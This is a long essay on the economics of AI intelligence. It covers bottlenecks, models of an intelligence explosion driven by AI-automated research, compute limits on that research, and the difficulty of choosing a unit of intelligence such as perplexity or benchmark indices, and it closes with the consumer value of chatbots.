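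The same reader thought that humanlike robots would make experiments at least ten times faster than having people carry them out. That is plausible where the delay comes from how fast and how many hours people work. But if an experiment takes 10 days of handling and 20 days of cell growth, robots that work ten times faster would cut the total only from 30 days to 21. A tenfold gain would require a different experiment, such as a simulation reliable enough to replace the cells.

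In the boldest reply, one critic expected energy production to grow more than ten-billionfold by 2035 if AI beat top human experts in 2027 and humanity went as fast as possible. Production would have to double about every three months for eight years, whereas the world's solar capacity has recently taken two to three years to double. It would end up around a million times as large as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so nearly all of it would have to come from space. More intellectual labour would help with the engineering, but it's hard to see how it could make construction that fast.

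The critics' case depends on how much physical input grows with intelligence. If θ stays at −1 but physical input eventually grows as I^0.3, doubling intelligence raises physical input by 23 per cent. Output is then 7.7 instead of 1.98 at I = 100, and 126 instead of just under 2 at I = 1,000,000. Returns still diminish, since one per cent more intelligence adds only about 0.3 per cent to output, but output no longer has a ceiling. The exponent of 0.3 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Amodei and his critics disagree about how large it is and how many years physical input takes to catch up.

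Part of Amodei's caution has little to do with intelligence. In another footnote, he says the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest society could absorb without extreme turbulence. If he expects people to slow the pace for that reason, his forecast could be right even if the critics are correct about what AI could do.

### Large gains without much smarter AI

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI could transform the economy in three ways, even if Chollet is right that human intelligence is already near its upper bound.

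One route is to make more copies of AI and robots. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but people can keep building data centres and robots for as long as they are willing to invest. Each person could then direct a growing number of machines. This route depends heavily on the robots, because copies of AI alone would run into the same ceiling as smarter AI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) also doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a strong counterexample in mathematics, where agents can easily check each other's results.

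Smith's next route is capturing unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that, if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Smith suggests that AI could watch people work through cameras and sensors, combine the tricks and propose improvements. Lagging companies could catch up faster. If they are two thirds as productive as the leaders, catching up would raise their output by half, but only once. Further gains would have to come from trying out new methods, which takes factory time.

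Finally, AI could exploit patterns too complex for a person to grasp. Linguists never found simple laws that would let a computer hold a conversation, yet language models can do it. Smith thinks economies, plasmas and turbulent air may have similar regularities, which he calls "cloud laws". The program AlphaFold has already exploited such patterns in proteins. It learned to predict their shapes from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. In fields without such data, someone has to collect it first. Smith credits a computer's ability to handle huge amounts of data rather than greater intelligence, but Amodei would probably count finding such patterns as intelligence.

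### When AI research speeds itself up

AI research is a good test of footnote 10 because it produces more intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it need not, because improvements may become harder to find.

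Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If it finds a way to run each AI researcher on half as much computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many. But it will find the easiest improvements first, so the next halving will take more work. The outcome depends on the return to research, r, the number of times research capacity doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

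In the simplest version, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Return to research (r) | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | Never |
| 1 | 6 months | Never |
| 1.07 | 3.9 months | 10.6 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 3.9 years |

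An r just above 1 would therefore produce an explosion in theory, but most of the acceleration would be years away. Infinite growth is impossible in any case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero, which cannot happen if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month. Progress could still be extremely fast. If monthly generations of AI were 2, 3, 4 and then 5 times as capable as their predecessors, the fourth would be 120 times as capable as the starting model.

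### Can better thinking replace experiments?

These calculations treat researchers as the only input to AI research, but it also needs computing power for experiments, such as trial runs of a new training method. If better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, the calculations are roughly right. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips will limit research however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether computing and researchers are substitutes. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during that time, and the laboratories used more of it per employee. Each one per cent fall in its relative price came with a 2.58 per cent rise in computing per employee. This elasticity of substitution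 of 2.58, equivalent to θ of about 0.61, suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so much that the price of each full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers could not work without such experiments. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

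The likelihood of an explosion depends on whether computing and researchers are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, AI researchers can make up for limited computing by designing and choosing their experiments better, and an explosion requires only a high enough return to research, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, the supply of chips caps the total research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. AI could loosen the cap by learning to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If runs a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments.

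The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. The lower figure would make the inputs weak complements, although its margin of error includes 1.

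### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring how much research speeds up as AI improves, whatever the reason. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more human researchers or computing power. In their model, this requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

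They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 4.5 points when its algorithms become twice as efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

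Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's models then gained about 16 points, and its staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by only 48 per cent. The researchers think even this is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and their work is only part of what research needs.

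An average over the whole period could also hide a recent rise. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They also warn of "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part limits further gains. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, even perfect code can only double the program's speed.

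Tadepalli comes closer to predicting an explosion. An explosion would require AI to take over research tasks and become cheaper to run, each quickly enough that its own return exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for becoming cheaper. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability.

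The estimate of 1.07 matters most because a fall of about 6 per cent would put it below the threshold. The estimate also depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient, the input Tadepalli's sources disagree about most. Their figures for annual improvement range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold. The lowest figure counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models. Many other improvements help mainly at large scale, so they may have looked valuable partly because companies kept training larger models. Companies could not keep doing that with a fixed stock of chips.

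Davidson thinks this bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their models do not grow much in that time. In his invented example, a company finds that its 2026 methods are a little over 3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods, but only 2.5 times as efficient when it tests both at the 2025 scale. The same correction would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.8. A bias too small to matter for a high estimate could therefore change the conclusion here.

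Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu found could be decisive. AI research could stall for lack of chips even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

### Naam's doubts and the replies

Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Their figure of 9 per cent implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of the gap could come from how much one trusts reports of AI's usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If productivity rose by that much over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7 times stronger.

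According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam also argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement speeds up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will require exponentially more money and computing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that companies lose more to friction and repeated work as they put more agents on a problem. Its author expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an explosion.

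The weakest part of Naam's case is now his claim, made in September, that progress showed no sign of speeding up. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress without that contribution. The figures rely on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the published version.

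Even if METR is right, the loop may not yet be self-sustaining. AI can make a company's researchers more productive while the company also buys more chips and hires more people, and progress could slow again if those inputs stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute kept growing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because developers can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a critic who said the hard part is choosing good measures and finding the data to train on. Patel points to measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he funded, which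 found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did in early training between 2019 and 2026. The main data improvements came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer to the worry about measures, but checking an AI experiment is much slower than checking a proof. To learn whether a new method improves a large model, a laboratory may have to train one. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore works best if small experiments are enough, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

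### High returns inside AI research and outside it

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other things of value. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore improve rapidly at writing efficient code and other easily checked work, but slowly at tasks where good data are scarce.

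Patel expects AI progress in one field to spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it later proved useful for generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems and are now useful in many other fields. He accepts that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. But he predicts that AI that is good at AI research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and that the resulting AI would be better at nearly everything.

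Historical evidence supports Patel on whether such improvements spread, but there is less evidence on how much they are worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Slow adoption could explain much of this, and AI was far weaker during the period the answers cover.

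Even broadly capable AI would still face the physical bottlenecks that limit the wider economy. Suppose the loop made AI a thousand times as capable in a year, in a field that starts with P = 1, I = 1 and θ = −1. With the same laboratories and machines, output would not quite double. If physical input eventually grew as I^0.3, output would rise nearly sixteenfold, but only after people or robots had expanded the equipment almost eightfold. The claim in footnote 10 could therefore be right for several years after an intelligence explosion and wrong later.

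## Can the marginal return to intelligence be measured?

Measuring a marginal return requires a unit of intelligence, a unit for the result, and a way to hold everything else constant while intelligence changes. Models such as Jones's assume all three. In practice each is hard to establish, and the unit of intelligence is the hardest.

### The choice of unit decides the answer

Suppose the value of an AI system is the natural logarithm of C, the computing power that went into it. Defining intelligence as ln C means that every extra unit of intelligence adds the same value. Defining it as C gives steeply diminishing returns, because the marginal return is then 1/C. Defining it as the square root of ln C gives increasing returns.

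| Computing power (C) | Value (ln C) | Marginal return if intelligence is ln C | Marginal return if intelligence is C | Marginal return if intelligence is √(ln C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 | 0.001 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 6.8 |

The three researchers agree about every machine and what it is worth. In general, changing the scale from I to J changes the marginal return from dV/dI to (dV/dI)·(dI/dJ), and dI/dJ depends only on the choice of scales. Data can therefore show that the return is positive, but not whether it is rising or falling until someone justifies the scale. Measuring the return in percentages, as an elasticity, solves the problem only when the scales differ just in unit size, as miles and kilometres do. In the example, the elasticity is 1 if intelligence is ln C, 2 if it is the square root of ln C, and 1/ln C if it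 is C.

Some conclusions hold on any scale of intelligence. If no machine, however capable, can raise output above 2, that ceiling exists whatever the unit. Comparisons between tasks also hold. Suppose a laboratory replaces one model with a better one, and its output of proofs rises by 50 per cent while its output of new materials rises by 5 per cent. The return to that upgrade was ten times as high in mathematics, because the change in intelligence was the same in both fields and cancels out. Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps with a task can therefore be answered by comparing tasks, without a unit of intelligence.

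### What Altman's claim amounts to

In *Three Observations*, Altman claimed that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources and that, as intelligence rises steadily, its value grows faster than exponentially. Both claims depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, but combining them removes intelligence and leaves a claim about how value relates to resources.

Let intelligence, I, be the base-10 logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, say as 10^(0.3·I), every tenfold increase in resources would double it. If value grew faster than exponentially, the multiple would keep rising. For example, if value were 10^(0.1·I²), going from I = 1 to I = 2 would double it, but going from I = 5 to I = 6 would multiply it by 12.6. Above I = 5, value would grow proportionally faster than resources.

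That is a strong claim, and researchers could test it without a theory of intelligence if they knew what AI companies spent and how much value their models created. The spending is fairly easy to estimate, but the value is not. The logarithm needs a separate justification. If it is just Altman's definition of intelligence, it cannot be wrong, but we learn nothing about machines from it. For it to be a finding, someone must have measured intelligence another way, on a scale with equal steps.

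### Test scores, indices and task lengths

The simplest candidate for such a scale is a test score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Scores much above 93 per cent are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. On this scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 11 times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. If both steps had added the same amount to the economy, the return per point would seem to have risen elevenfold, largely because GPT-4 was already close to the highest achievable score.

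The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids that ceiling by combining many tests, so that harder tests can still distinguish models that have mastered the easy ones. Its method assumes that a model's score on any test follows a particular S-shaped curve as capability rises. On the standard curve, going from 50 to 73 per cent, from 73 to 88 and from 88 to 95 are equal steps in capability. This spacing depends on the assumed curve, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

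The index also has no natural zero. For a model that scores 150, one per cent is 1.5 points, but if Epoch AI added 100 to every score, one per cent would be 2.5 points. An elasticity calculated from the index would then change even though the models had not. Returns per point avoid this problem, but they still depend on the shape of the scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 4.5 points when its algorithms become twice as efficient, which implies that the index is roughly logarithmic. Returns will therefore diminish less when measured on the index than on a scale based on computing power.

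Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can even depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on some measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but none on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If AI's contribution to output had grown steadily, returns would have fallen on the measures that showed an acceleration but stayed constant on WeirdML V2.

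The length of tasks that AI can complete looks more promising because it has a true zero and a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling rate of task lengths changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every length by 2.3 would not change an elasticity, but it would make the return per extra hour wrong by the same factor.

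A more basic difficulty is that task length grows exponentially. If AI added the same value every year, marginal returns would be constant when measured against an index that rises by the same amount each year, but when measured against task length they would halve each time it doubled.

### Could perplexity be the unit?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which needs no test questions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of text. He also wants developers to use perplexity in setting shared limits on AI.

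Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes perplexity as a score for how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the log-perplexity. A probability of 50 per cent contributes 0.69 and a probability of 25 per cent contributes 1.39, so a lower score is better.

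*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these scores, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

Log-perplexity changes smoothly, which is an advantage over a test that models either pass or fail. Raschka points out that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but he finds that it still tracks real-world performance remarkably well. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.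 Without such predictions, two falls of 0.08 in the score can't be treated as equal gains in ability.

The scale also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Nobody knows where that floor is. On OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that any model could remove if the floor were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20. A researcher who measured intelligence by distance from the floor therefore couldn't tell how large the improvement was.

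### A break in one trend but not the others

In METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If log-perplexity is the unit of intelligence, one year at the new pace adds as much intelligence as seven years at the old one. Unless AI's contribution to output also began to grow seven times as fast, the return to intelligence must have dropped sharply in 2026.

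Yet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows such a break. On those scales, the same models and output would show no sudden fall in returns. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Perplexity does not capture this ability because it scores one token at a time. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

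The break may also have more to do with OpenAI than with AI progress in general. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress all at once. This is plausible, and a comparison with other companies could test it. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The blog expresses doubt about this, but OpenAI admits that it had little text for the test.

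Comparisons between models can also go wrong because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90. If one developer's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, the error per token is 0.90. If the other's divides it into 90 longer tokens, the error per token is 1.00. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

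Anthropic's chief science officer raised more fundamental objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game and expects limits based on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

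OpenAI's record supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although models learned to reason through long problems in that time. The return per unit of log-perplexity would be enormous for those years, because log-perplexity leaves out nearly all of the improvement in intelligence.

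Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress perplexity misses in open weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores did overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was much the same when Ivanov calculated perplexity on code as on ordinary web text. It may not hold for the leading closed models. If it does, perplexity misses about half of the progress, which makes it useful for tracking pretraining but a poor unit for the intelligence that people buy.

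### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), the writer Mike Brock argues that the search for a unit of intelligence wrongly assumes that intelligence is a quantity. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who in 1997 distinguished attributes that can only be ordered from those that can also be added. Length can be added, because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Nobody has shown that an amount of intelligence is made up of smaller amounts in this way, and Michell accused psychologists of building tests without checking whether this was true.

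Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Similarly, an IQ of 140 ranks above an IQ of 70 but does not mean twice as much intelligence. Brock makes the same objection to Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence", which is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in intelligence.

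Brock's argument succeeds against Altman's phrase and against any claim that returns are rising or falling on an unexamined scale, but it does not establish the claim in his essay's title. An attribute can be a quantity even if people have so far only managed to rank it. Brock can say that diamond is four times as hard as corundum, for example, only because scientists found a better measure of hardness than scratching. His evidence does support his more careful statement that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities.

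Economists also lack a natural unit for capital. They cannot add a lathe to a delivery van in physical units, so they add up the prices of machines instead. Brock rejects prices as a measure of intelligence because a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. He is right, but economists can still ask what a better model is worth without saying how much more intelligent it is.

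A greater problem is that models might not have a consistent ranking by intelligence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in abilities that matter for AI research, but also that these are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, despite their strength in coding. If one model is better at code and another at judgement, neither is smarter overall, and the return to choosing the first over the second could be positive in software and negative in philosophy.

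Brock mentions the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. A similar pattern among AI models makes a single index reasonable. The pattern supports a rough ranking of models but cannot show that the steps between them are equal.

### What counts as a result?

Results are easier to count than intelligence, but it is easy to count the wrong ones. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort,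 compared with about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is a large improvement in the ability to do paid work, but the score does not measure how much value the agents would add. Suppose a project costs $500 from a freelancer, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the attempt costs $50. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. Compared with hiring the freelancer immediately, the client would lose $57.50 on average at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, save $35 at 21 per cent and save about $137 at 41.3 per cent. The score roughly doubles between the last two cases, but the saving almost quadruples. If checking cost $200 instead, even the best agent would not be worth using.

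The client's saving is also different from a gain in output. The project gets done either way, so the economy produces more only if the freelancer then does other useful work. The index counts only projects that match a professional's work, so exceptional quality doesn't raise it further, and a nearly finished project that a person could complete in an hour doesn't raise it at all.

Jones suggests measuring the value of the result itself, for example as a firm's value added (its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) or as quality-adjusted years of life. These units have a true zero and allow comparisons between fields. But they depend on choices about prices and the worth of a year of life, so two researchers could agree on what AI achieved and still calculate different returns.

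### Why a falling price is not a return

There is better data on the price of AI than on almost anything else in this area. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for $0.0004. The price in this example fell about 725-fold in less than 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

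The estimate tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance. Measuring a marginal return instead requires varying intelligence and measuring what the change achieves. Answering 1,000 of those science questions now costs 40 cents instead of $300, but the answers are no more useful than they were. The price would have fallen just as fast whatever they were worth.

Prices of different models at the same time are more informative. If a company pays an extra $1,000 a month for a stronger model when a weaker one is available, it presumably expects the improvement to be worth at least that much. This gives a minimum expected value for the upgrade without requiring a unit of intelligence. But the actual benefit may differ from what the buyer expects. The premium also depends on competition, and could disappear if a rival released an equally good model, even if the benefit stayed the same.

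### Jones's plan for using benchmarks

Jones proposes to estimate, one field at a time, the three main quantities in his model of research: the share of tasks that machines do (γ), their average productivity (M), and the strength of bottlenecks (θ). Researchers would first define the result and list every task that contributes to it, then measure what AI and people achieve per dollar on each task. If AI solves ten problems for a dollar and a person solves one for five dollars, AI has a cost advantage of 50. A task counts towards γ if AI's cost advantage on it is at least 1.

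The next step is to average the advantages, and here ordinary benchmarks can mislead. A test score is usually a plain average, which suits an exam because a good answer in one place makes up for a bad one elsewhere. In a rocket, it does not. With θ = −1, Jones's formula for averaging machine productivity becomes

M = [average of 1/√m]^(−2)

where m is productivity on a single task. If AI has an advantage of 100 on half of its tasks and 1 on the other half, the plain average is 50.5, but Jones's average is only 3.3. A benchmark that reported the first number would greatly exaggerate how much AI speeds up research.

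Jones's example is PaperBench, which tests AI on replicating 20 machine-learning papers and breaks the work into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. It also records how well people do and how long they and the AI take, so it contains most of the data required for the plan. The best AI completed 21 per cent of the tasks in 2025, but that result is now too old to use as an estimate of γ. Researchers could run the same calculation with current models, then compare successful replications per dollar with and without AI.

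Replication leaves out deciding what to study, an important part of research. METR's finding that AI could not design a useful evaluation suggests that a γ based on replication would be too high for research as a whole. The list of tasks would also need regular updates, because people may take on new work as AI takes over the old.

To find θ, Jones recommends experiments that change the inputs to particular tasks and measure the effect on the final result. Such experiments can be more informative with AI than with human teams, because ordinary differences between researchers are too small to distinguish θ = −1 from θ = −0.5. Larger changes make the difference clearer. In the formula with two equally weighted inputs, a tenfold increase in one input multiplies output by 1.82 if θ = −1 and by 2.31 if θ = −0.5. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by 1.98 and 3.31, respectively. AI may make changes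 that large possible on some tasks, whereas no experimenter can make a human scientist work a hundred times as fast.

### One team, several models

The marginal return to intelligence could be measured directly by giving the same team models of different strength and changing nothing else. For example, laboratories that design proteins to bind to a target could each take on a series of similar projects with the same staff, deadline and number of laboratory tests. Each project would be randomly assigned a model, and the team would not know which one it had. The difference in the number of working proteins between models would be the return to that upgrade.

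Existing experiments cover parts of this measurement. Wang and colleagues gave the same tasks to agents with weaker and stronger models, but without human teams or laboratories. OpenAI's protein experiment used a laboratory but tested designs from only one model.

The experiment would be more useful if another random draw gave half of the projects twice as many laboratory tests. Under the CES formula with equal weights, a small percentage increase in physical input P raises output by that percentage multiplied by

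P^θ / (P^θ + I^θ)

This fraction rises with intelligence when θ is negative, so extra tests help more with a smarter model, and it falls when θ is positive. The table assumes that the stronger model is ten times as intelligent as the weaker one and that the two inputs start out equal.

| Bottleneck exponent (θ) | Gain from doubling laboratory tests with the weaker model | Gain from doubling them with the stronger model |
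|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 21% |

The experimenters could tell the two cases apart by knowing only which model was stronger, without knowing that it was ten times as intelligent. They could estimate the size of θ as well as its sign by varying the number of tests over a wider range, because tests have a natural unit even if intelligence does not. A ranking of models, which even Brock's argument allows, would therefore be enough to answer one of the most important questions in the economics of AI.

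Such an experiment would still be hard to run. If results vary between projects by about half of their average, detecting a 50 per cent gain with the usual standards would take about 16 projects for each model, and detecting a 10 per cent gain would take almost 400. A project in biology can last months, by which time both models may be out of date. The experimenters would also have to choose whether to give both models the same number of tokens, which would isolate the benefit of a smarter model, or the same budget, which would show whether the smarter model was the better purchase.

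The answer would apply to a laboratory that upgrades while others do not. If every laboratory upgraded at once, they would all want more equipment, technicians and testing capacity, and the resulting higher prices and longer queues would offset some of the gain a laboratory would get from upgrading alone.

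## Does a high return mean that people benefit?

A laboratory that measured the return to a better model would learn how much extra output the model gave it, but not whether people were better off. People can benefit a lot or a little, whatever the size of the return.

### Water, diamonds and chatbots

In 1776 Adam Smith pointed out that water is far more useful than diamonds but costs far less. Economists explained why in the 1870s. A price depends on what the next unit is worth to people, and water is so plentiful that the next unit is worth little. Suppose a household would pay $100 a day for its first bucket of water, $50 for the second, $20 for the third, $5 for the fourth and $1 for the fifth. At $1 a bucket, it buys five. The fifth is worth only $1, but the five together are worth $176. A household with no water gets no benefit from it, even though the marginal value is then at its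 highest, $100.

Intelligence follows the same pattern in the formula for bottlenecks. At θ = −1, P = 1 and I = 10, the marginal product of intelligence is only 0.017, but removing all intelligence would cut output from 1.82 to zero. A low marginal return can therefore mean that people have already received most of the benefit.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the total value of chatbots to their users. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies only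 about $14.2 billion in 2025, so the price of AI, like that of water, is a poor measure of its total value.

The $124.50 average depends heavily on the 12 per cent of users who refused even $500. If we count each of those refusals as $500, they contribute $60 of the average. The median user would have accepted $11.40. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the money is real.

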